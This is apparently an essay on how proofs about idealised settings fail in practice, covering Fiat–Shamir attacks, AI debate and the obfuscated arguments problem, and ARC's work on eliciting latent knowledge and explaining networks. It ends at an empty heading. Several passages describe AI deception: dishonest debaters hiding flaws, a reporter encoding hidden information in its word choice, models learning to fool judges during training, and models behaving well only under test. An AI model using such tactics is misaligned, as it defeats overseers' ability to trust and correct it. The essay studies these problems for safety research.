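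Experts disagreed about the danger. Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, called the setting "still highly contrived" and did not expect real-world attacks to follow. Justin Thaler, of Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thought people were unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part, because other programs would probably be more efficient. Canetti was more worried, because complex code is hard to audit and someone might slip the malicious part in. The cryptographer Eylon Yogev believed attackers could easily use the method to steal money.

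Thaler's argument is fairly reassuring if an operator fixes one program and outsiders review it. But it offers little protection when anyone may submit a program, since an attacker doesn't care whether their program is efficient.

### Repairs and further attacks

The paper suggested a fix that requires the hash function to be more complex than the program. Polyhedra, a company whose Expander system was of the vulnerable type, quickly adopted it. In *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, Arnon and Yogev (2025) considered this kind of restriction highly impractical, because hash functions are meant to be simple and proof systems to handle large programs.

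Arnon and Yogev proposed making the challenge slow to compute. The prover must first solve a puzzle that takes more steps than the program contains, then include the solution in the hash's input. The verifier can check the solution quickly. The program is too small to solve the puzzle, and the attacker cannot supply the solution as input, since changing the program's input changes the puzzle. They proved this secure in a model where programs can query the random oracle, but only for protocols with three messages. They accept that an attack on a real hash function might exploit something their model leaves out.

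*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved, including variants of the Spartan and Aurora proof systems. Fenzi's repair is to compute the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program, which makes the system provably as secure as the underlying protocol. This blocks one way of attacking the system, but someone still has to show that the underlying protocol is secure with a real hash function.

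Thaler had said that he worried more about bugs in the near term, and he was right to. In March 2026, OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* reported that six systems, including Expander, did not always put the whole public claim into the hash before generating challenges. An attacker could see the challenge first, adjust the claim to fit it, and so prove a false statement without any of the theory above.

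Other researchers have been finding where the method is safe. Guan and Yogev's *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model* gives the first version of Micali's short proofs that is provably secure with a real hash function. This version requires indistinguishability obfuscation, so nobody will use it soon, but it shows that no attack can defeat every version of Micali's design. Ganesh and Weiss's *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (2026) proves Fiat–Shamir secure without an oracle for a class of zero-knowledge proofs with many rounds.

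At least one later paper, *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), proves results only about the interactive protocol, and cites the 2025 attack to explain why it makes no claim about the version that runs in practice. Fiat–Shamir itself remains in use, and Orrù and Yun were still updating a draft specification of it, *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2026), in November.

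### Research and reliance

Cryptographers would have lost a great deal by abandoning the random oracle in 1998. The counterexample raised a good question about what separates protocols that are safe with a real hash function from those that are not, and cryptographers have been answering it piece by piece ever since. That research put nobody's money at risk, but using the method to protect a blockchain did, and the theorem had already shown that a proof with an oracle could not justify this use by itself. The unanswered counterexample was a reason both to do more research and to avoid depending on the method where a false proof would do serious harm.

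A defender of the method can reply that decades of safe use are evidence too. If a system has worked n times without failing, and future uses resemble past ones, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure per use is below about 3/n. After 3,000 successes, that limit is about one in a thousand. This reply is strong for signatures. Their basic design has changed little, attackers have had plenty of reason to look for weaknesses, and Halevi's worry about a mirage has become less plausible with time.

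The reply is much weaker for general proof systems. An attacker can choose the program, so future uses need not resemble past ones, and one malicious program is enough for an attack, however many honest ones came before it. A lack of attacks is also weaker evidence when few people know what to look for, and even the Ethereum Foundation's cryptographers were unfamiliar with earlier work on protocols that fail with any hash function. Most of the long record came from simpler uses of Fiat–Shamir, and people extended their trust to a new use that had the feature the counterexample exploits.

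### Failures that nobody can repair

Alignment tools have begun to use Fiat–Shamir. *VRMaaS* (2026) describes a service that scores an AI's answers and uses Fiat–Shamir proofs to tie each score to a declared scoring model. Its prototype hashes the full public claim before every challenge, which guards against the kind of bug OtterSec found. If someone forged a proof anyway, developers who noticed could discard the scores and retrain the AI.

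An alignment method may have a gap like the one in the random oracle method. A researcher might prove that a training procedure is safe with an ideal overseer, then use real people as overseers. The AI could exploit facts about those people that the proof left out, much as an attacker can exploit the code of a real hash function.

The difference is how much is lost if the method fails. Suppose relying on a method brings a benefit B over the best alternative, and the method fails with probability p, causing a loss L. Relying on it is worthwhile only if B is greater than pL. For a blockchain, L is roughly the money at stake, and Polyhedra could patch its system after a warning. If the failure is an AI that people can no longer correct, L includes everything they would have done afterwards, so p has to be extremely small. Safe use of weaker systems cannot show that p is that small, because those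 systems were never capable of causing such a failure. Yudkowsky's point about the first really dangerous try applies here, since nobody would be able to patch the system afterwards. Studying the method takes much the same resources in both cases.

Halevi's argument has some merit even here. If developers are going to deploy a powerful AI regardless, a method with a known flaw may well be better than no method, and they should use it alongside other safeguards. But having the method does not justify giving the AI more power. That would raise L based on a proof that does not cover the real system.

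## AI debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

In AI debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person decides which is right. The first proof that this could work assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, so, like the random oracle method, it had a gap between theory and practice. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could exploit the gap, and they had no fix. Later protocols stop that debater from winning, but they also reject some honest arguments.

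### The original hope

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems whose work is too long or difficult for people to check. The debaters are equally capable and may be two copies of one model. Training rewards the winner, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One AI has written a change to a program that is too large for the judge to review in the time available. A second AI claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second objects to a step that calls a library, and the first quotes the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use,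 so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

Each round of a debate replaces a large claim with a smaller one that supports it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes described one debater as having a tree of claims in mind while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the second debater is good at finding flaws and still reaches a sound leaf, the judge can trust the whole tree. A tree that splits in two at each of 100 levels has 2¹⁰⁰ leaves, but a debate follows only one path through it.

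Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that in a debate with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano later extended this to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that it is tempting to conclude that a person could supervise models that solve such problems.

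The sum-check protocol lets a single prover convince a judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but it fails when the answer depends on a black box, such as an oracle or human judgment. Adding a second debater with opposing interests extends the result to these cases, but the honest debater must know, at every branch, which part of a false argument contains the flaw.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

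Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions, with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate update* describes several problems that they could fix by changing the rules. For instance, a dishonest debater could say something ambiguous and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their rules for AI debaters therefore save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can ask the copy what it meant, and the copy doesn't know how the debate went afterwards.

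"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem with AI debate and reports no fix for it. An obfuscated argument has a few false steps among many true ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so they know the argument contains a mistake, but neither knows where it is. The honest debater can only reply that any given step has a small chance of being wrong.

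They also describe a general recipe for obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and give real support to the answer. The debater then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has enough false premises to derive almost anything.

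Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might take too much computation. The new finding was that people could often create debates with this problem in ordinary language, and that the resulting arguments looked much like honest ones.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters argue about whether it has any factors. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, 2⁹⁰ would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13.

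The honest debater runs such a test on RSA-2048 and proves that the test is reliable, using a lemma and a demonstration that the lemma is enough. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

One of these must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which. A debater who could always pick the correct half would find a factor after about a thousand halvings, and so could factor the number.

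The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its two steps must be wrong but that it is hard to tell which. If the judge checks steps at random, the honest proof always passes and the dishonest one almost always does.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the reliability proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The physics arguments worried them more because they found no such difference between them. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest trees had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the argument filled in, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a leaf. If 30 independent steps all have to hold and each is 99% certain, the conclusion is only 74% certain.

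### What debate could still verify

When debaters can use obfuscated arguments, a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would find a flaw. The argument must therefore be small enough to search, or robust enough that only a large number of errors could make its conclusion false. Barnes and Christiano describe this limit using complexity classes. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from NEXP to MA, the problems whose answers have proofs that a computer using random numbers can check in polynomial time. Arguments of that size don't need elaborate debate, because both debaters could write out everything and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read it all.

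Debate might still help with arguments too long for a person to read, if they are small compared with the computation used in training. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something because of concepts built up over many cases, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A trained model may similarly reach an answer quickly through internal methods that don't help it find a flaw in an argument built from human concepts.

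### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first major reply, works within the limit. It uses the example of an AI that drafts a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. One debater writes out the full argument that the contract is correct. The other predicts how a person would judge each step and looks for a faulty one. The human judge has to examine only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the contract is.

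If solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors. The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 no longer works, because writing it out in full would require going through an astronomical number of possible factors.

The drawback is that debaters can no longer examine one part of an argument and leave the rest unwritten. In the software example, the first AI would have to document how every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every possible criticism in advance. An honest debater therefore cannot make an argument that is too long to write out in full.

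*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) also finds that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript. This saves scarce human time, but the difficulty in 2020 was how much work the honest debater had to do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* tried to reduce that work by letting the second debater create related sub-problems with planted solutions. This worked in some cases and failed in others.

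### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false part.

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim where she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
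4. The debate continues on that sub-claim. Alice gains if Bob's next estimates disagree with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they disagree in the other direction. The stakes rise each round, and in the last round human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, he will probably be off by only about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

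Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can say exactly the same about a true claim that needs all ten sub-claims. His estimates are again only slightly wrong, and an honest Alice gains very little too. The protocol therefore works for honest provers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

Pr[the conclusion is wrong] ≤ ρε.

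In Bob's story about the ten sub-claims, ε is 0.1 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ must be at least 10. When ρ is small, Bob can deny a true conclusion only if he is badly wrong about at least one sub-claim, and Alice can point to that sub-claim.

Debate needs stable arguments to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice lies, Bob can keep her reward low even when her argument is unstable. But she also loses if she tells the truth and has only an unstable argument. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and Irving show that a claim has a stable argument if enough independent evidence supports it, although a judge may find it hard to tell whether the evidence is independent.

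The theorem has other limits. It guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions. Bob's work grows roughly as 8 to the power of the number of sub-claims, so each claim can be split into only a few. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a reasonably small program could play Bob's part well, but training still has to find one.

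The main theorem of the first version was also wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each sub-claim given the earlier ones, when it should have used its overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues includes their correction.

### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 announcement, Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In her view, the problem had always been to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, since anyone can stop the dishonest ones by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in the 2020 post.

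Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked whether Barnes had already known that the damage fell on honest arguments. He suggested that if she had, most other people who knew about the problem should still change their minds a good deal. Irving agreed with Barnes and added that experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem, so too little practical work had gone into it.

Barnes is right about the original counterexample, because the protocol rejects the honest argument along with the dishonest one. Pfau's point also has some merit, because a method that sometimes withholds approval is much safer than one that rewards a skilled liar.

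Barnes thought the problem might still be manageable for two reasons. First, it might rarely arise in practice. Her recipe for building obfuscated arguments might fail for most claims, or honest debaters might usually have a short, stable argument for what they know. She suspected that the honest debaters in her experiments could have made more use of independent lines of evidence. But the translation problem that had troubled iterated amplification seemed to her an easy exception. Second, a better protocol might detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. For example, mathematicians can often judge a proposed lemma quickly, but they have no similar intuition about where the factors of a huge number lie.

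### Sixty-six papers out of ninety-nine

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose an AI called Alice has written a research paper, and the debate is about whether one of the paper's statistical assumptions is justified. The debaters agree that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

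Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. The other debater, Bob, doesn't need to know beforehand which papers are bad. He picks one of the 66 claims at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about one in four) of picking a false one.

If Alice says instead that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would overturn her conclusion. Checking one paper at random might find it only one time in 50, and Bob could be sure only by checking all 50. The rules let Bob object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support her.

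Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity. Give each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is the sensitivity, ρ. With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17:

ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9.

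If an error in any one of 50 supporting papers is enough to undermine a conclusion, each paper gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. More generally, ρ is q when a conclusion needs all of its q parts. Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each sub-claim, so if the conclusion is false, he picks a false sub-claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ. This ρ is the same quantity as in the 2025 stability condition.

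The debate continues on the sub-claim that Bob picked until it reaches one that a person can judge. If there are d levels, Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose there are three levels, each claim rests on 99 others, and every majority is about as comfortable as 66 out of 99:

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debates needed to catch a lie, on average, at most | 4³ | 64 |
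| Leaves in the full tree | 99³ | 970,299 |

About 190 debates would catch a lie with 95% probability, which is far less work than going through the whole tree.

The dishonest argument about RSA-2048 fails under these rules. The smaller prime factor has about 1,024 bits, so there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ numbers to rule out. To get down to single numbers in ten levels, Alice would have to split each claim into about 2¹⁰² parts. An error in any one part would overturn the claim, so Bob would object immediately. If she split each claim into only two parts, the sensitivity would be low, but the debate would need about a thousand levels.

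Unlike the 2025 protocol, the new one has a guarantee that covers every question, not just the average. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Under the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy might depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and Irving had said that the approach needed Bob to know whatever Alice knew. Under the new protocol, Bob only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on its parts.

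### Why a cleverer set of rules is not enough

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better with only black-box access to human judgment. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

judgments. In the example with three levels and ρ = 4, being right 95% of the time takes at least 58. This holds even if Bob is honest, helps the judge and can see the whole tree from the start.

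This is because, however a checker distributes m queries about a sound argument, there is a set of leaves that would overturn the conclusion if they were false, and the checker has at most an m/ρᵈ chance of querying any of them. If the human judgments on exactly those leaves were different, the checker would usually see the same answers and reach the same verdict, which would now be wrong. Fortnow and Sipser built their oracle world in much the same way.

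The bound counts both the judgments that people make and the ones that Bob predicts on his own. One human judgment can be enough for the 2023 protocol, but only because its debaters work through the entire argument.

Barak got around the black-box limit on zero-knowledge proofs by using the verifier's program. Li and colleagues think this approach is implausible for human judgment, because a protocol would have to "read the code" behind it. They hope a milder assumption about judgment will help, and they also suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

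Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe one milder assumption. They wanted to remove the second debater because they doubted that two AIs would be equally able and that one of them would be truthful. A single prover is enough if the conclusion still holds when a small share of judgments are wrong, a condition that Li and colleagues point out is a special case of low sensitivity. A single prover is also enough if the judgments follow a low-degree polynomial, in which case the verifier needs only one query. A database can be written as such a polynomial, but nobody has shown that human judgment has any such structure.

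About half of the 2020 counterexample has an answer. In theory, a dishonest debater can no longer win reliably by hiding a flaw that nobody can find, as long as people judge the final claims correctly and developers can run enough debates. But an honest debater whose only argument depends on every step still cannot win, and the lower bound rules out fixing this with better rules alone. That failure is safe for any single question, but it could still matter for safety overall, because Christiano's method also rejects an algorithm so weak that developers would prefer an unsafe alternative.

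### A safety case with missing parts

In 2025 Marie Buhl, Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. They argue that training has made the AI good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that the company can tolerate occasional errors.

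Obfuscated arguments threaten the second step because an AI could become good at debate by learning to hide flaws in its arguments. The newer protocols make that step more plausible for questions with stable arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the case also requires a reward signal that developers can trust, and assumptions about convergence and exploration. Training has to settle on the honest play that the theorems describe, and the AI has to try enough strategies for training to find it.

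Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch "has a lot more holes to fill", including that a debater might hide information in its choice of sub-claims and that people make systematic errors. A commenter under the 2025 announcement asked what would happen if judges always rated cheerful claims as probable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate a huge tree of human judgments, so if the judgments are biased, the whole tree may give the wrong answer even when the debate works perfectly. He was especially concerned about using debate to check automated safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

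Researchers can state some of the missing parts more precisely than others. Stability is an exact condition, comparable to Gentry's limit on the depth of decryption, and researchers can calculate whether a given argument meets it. Nobody has a similar test for whether human errors are small enough or whether training has explored enough.

### Experiments with language models

In early experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and much less when the judge could see everything.

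Elasky and colleagues tested this second situation on programming and logic puzzles, with one model proposing an answer, another criticizing it and a weaker one judging. For three of five pairs of models, the judge performed 7 to 16 percentage points better with the critic than when the proposer argued alone. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarizing them. Removing the later rounds of argument had no measurable effect, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent criticism.

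*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate in training, which is closer to its intended purpose. A model from Google's Gemini family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the answers. When the solver trained alone, it gradually learned to fool the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers.

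The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but acknowledge that the limit also prevents the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew well. They arranged for about half to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. In one comparison, GPT-5.2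 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could have been due to chance.

These experiments are good evidence that criticism can help a weaker judge, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had one solution and one criticism, and the debates Carro and colleagues used had three short turns on each side. None of them gave a dishonest debater a deep tree of arguments in which to hide a flaw, so Barnes's hope that the problem rarely arises is still largely untested. Irving wanted new sets of questions designed to provoke the problem. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who study each debate closely, and thought researchers should ask whether debate finds the right answer very reliably, instead of whether it beats a baseline. With only two answers to choose from, 57.6% is far from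 very reliable.

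## The Alignment Research Center's search for explanations of neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to judge an AI by what goes on inside it, rather than by what it says, as people do in AI debate. In 2021 ARC's researchers looked for a way to train a model to report honestly whether a diamond was still in its vault, even if someone had faked the camera footage. They found a counterexample to every method they considered. They now want a mathematical method for explaining why a neural network behaves as it does, but so far it works well only for untrained networks.

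### Two failed ways to pick the honest reporter

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting an AI to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. Christiano, Cotra and Xu had given up on solving this with better training data, so they needed a training rule that would favor the honest reporter over the one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe.

One proposal was to prefer the simpler reporter, because an honest reporter only has to look up information the AI already has, while a dishonest one has to contain a model of a human observer. The counterexample is an AI that uses concepts very unfamiliar to humans. The honest reporter would have to translate those concepts into human terms, and the translation may keep getting longer as the AI becomes more capable, while the model of the observer stays the same size. If the translation takes ten million lines of code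 and the model of the observer takes one million, choosing the simpler reporter means choosing the dishonest one.

Another proposal, from ARC's prize contest, was to reward the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which must make predictions about the vault using only the reporter's answers. If the diamond were gone, an honest answer would help the second AI more than a report of what a mistaken observer believes. But a dishonest reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words. For example, it could use "the diamond is safe" when the diamond is safe and "the diamond is quite safe" when a thief has it. The second AI would learn the code, while people would still be reading false statements.

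ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes a different plan, in which researchers would define mathematically what counts as an explanation, find explanations for a model's important behaviours, and then check whether each new instance of a behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives. In the vault, the cameras normally show a diamond because a diamond is there. If they show a diamond for some other reason, the check should raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and on the final check, and considered finding the explanations the main technical risk.

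### Estimates without proofs

A heuristic explanation would be a mathematical argument, written in a formal language for computers, that supports an estimate without proving it. It could be as long as the network itself, and ARC does not expect anyone to read it.

Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. Near one billion, about one number in 21 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about one n in 430, and similar estimates for larger numbers suggest that there are infinitely many such pairs. But the same reasoning gives the same estimate for n and n + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Accounting for this reduces the estimate to zero. ARC believes that whenever a heuristic estimate is this wrong, someone could in principle point to a reason.

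ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. In a 2026 overview of the agenda, Mike Winer of ARC offers a rule of thumb, which is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have. In his example, a whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that the scores are balanced and unrelated to each other. It therefore counts every unchecked number as zero and estimates 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. That is much closer to the truth. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the scores cancel about as well as coin tosses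 would.

An AI that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere will fool anyone who extrapolates from the tests. A mechanistic estimator is useful against this kind of deception because it uses a good test result as information about the input tested, and predicts good behaviour on other inputs only if there is a reason to.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which give every input a different output.

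Take a circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of them has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is roughly

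e^(−2ⁿ),

which for n = 10 is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits do have property P. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input ending in zeros always comes out ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V such that:

- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string π of polynomial length makes V(C, π) = 1;
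- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no advice string does.

The second condition prevents V from accepting everything, but it allows occasional mistakes. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would imply NP = coNP, which few theorists believe.

ARC reached this version after discarding two others. It began with circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check most of those by trying a few inputs, without any advice. It then tried circuits that never output a string of zeros, which a few trials could not settle. Both versions also had the problem that ordinary random circuits often ignore their inputs. ARC says it would revise the wording again if someone found another trivial solution. A critic could fairly say that this protects the conjecture from refutation, but ARC also says that if the conjecture is false for a deeper reason, it may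 lose faith that networks are explainable and change direction. ARC suspects that the conjecture can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds Gowers's principle plausible but dubious. He is most worried by the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every multiple of four there is a square table of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but Matolcsi and his colleagues found no simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason it was true.

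### Matching random sampling

Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, it does not provide a way to find explanations or use them. *Competing with sampling* sets out a more practical goal, which ARC adopted in 2025. Suppose developers can detect an AI's catastrophic actions reliably but slowly, and want to know how often the AI will take one. If it does so on one in 10¹⁸ inputs, they would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find out by sampling. But suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the developers know what the conditions are and that they are independent, they can estimate each chance separately with about a million runs and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all.

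The matching sampling principle holds that for every type of network M, some mechanistic estimator G is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. G therefore has to satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(θ, c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(θ, c, x)],

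where θ stands for the network's parameters, x is a random input, and π is an explanation at most a fixed multiple as long as θ. The context c works like a question chosen at random after someone has written π. Without it, π could simply state the answer.

ARC aims only to match sampling because some of what a network does may be effectively random, in which case no shortcut exists. It hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling everywhere will do far better on trained networks, which are highly structured. Under a stronger version of the principle, called "train and explain", a second program can build the explanation during training, in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If that doubled the cost of training, ARC would consider the extra expense small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe.

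ARC's best results are for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, with random parameters. Its algorithm describes the inputs by their cumulants, which include the mean of each variable, its variance, and measures of how two or more variables vary together. It then estimates the cumulants of each layer from those of the layer before. With more computation, it can track larger groups of neurons. With 1,000 neurons per layer and as much computation as ten million runs of the network, it tracks individual neurons and pairs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that for wide networks the algorithm beats sampling in theory and in practice, without running the network. ARC has since opened a public contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. It also has estimators that compete with sampling on several problems outside neural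 networks, such as how often a random logical formula is true.

These results are progress on estimation, but they show little about explanation, because a random network has learned nothing and the explanation π can therefore be empty. In a trained network, the cumulants the algorithm leaves out may be the largest. In 2025 ARC was partway through developing a method for very wide networks with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the final layer.

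In 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. ARC replied in the comments that it cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. These are tiny networks, one with 432 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Matolcsi said in 2025 that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" by a method that worked on several networks doing different tasks of this kind.

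### Facts that a network cannot explain

Matolcsi set out his objections in three posts after leaving ARC. ARC supported the project and presented the posts on its blog. Matolcsi warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, so he may have missed some of their answers.

Matolcsi's biggest worry is what he calls empirical regularities. If someone types "Barack" into the language model GPT-2, it continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which is inside the network. Anyone explaining the network has to accept this as a brute fact about its training data. But if they also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves nicely when asked to, they would overlook a model that does so only because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. Matolcsi could not see how to distinguish these two cases.

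In 2025, ARC planned to avoid drawing a line by using a scoring rule that would reward the search for explaining important things. The search would work through them until its computing budget ran out. Matolcsi thought this left the hardest part unsolved. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity looks better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards better explanations might use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's physics, which the model doesn't know, and never reach the part where the model plans to deceive people. To avoid this, the search would have to explain only what the model understands. For a tiny network that finds the second-largest number in a list, Matolcsi doubts it makes sense to ask what the model understands.

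He found a similar difficulty with explanations that rely on someone's goals. We expect food on shop shelves because competent people have the job of putting it there, even if we don't know how they do it. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the camera image equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the footage.

### ARC's replies

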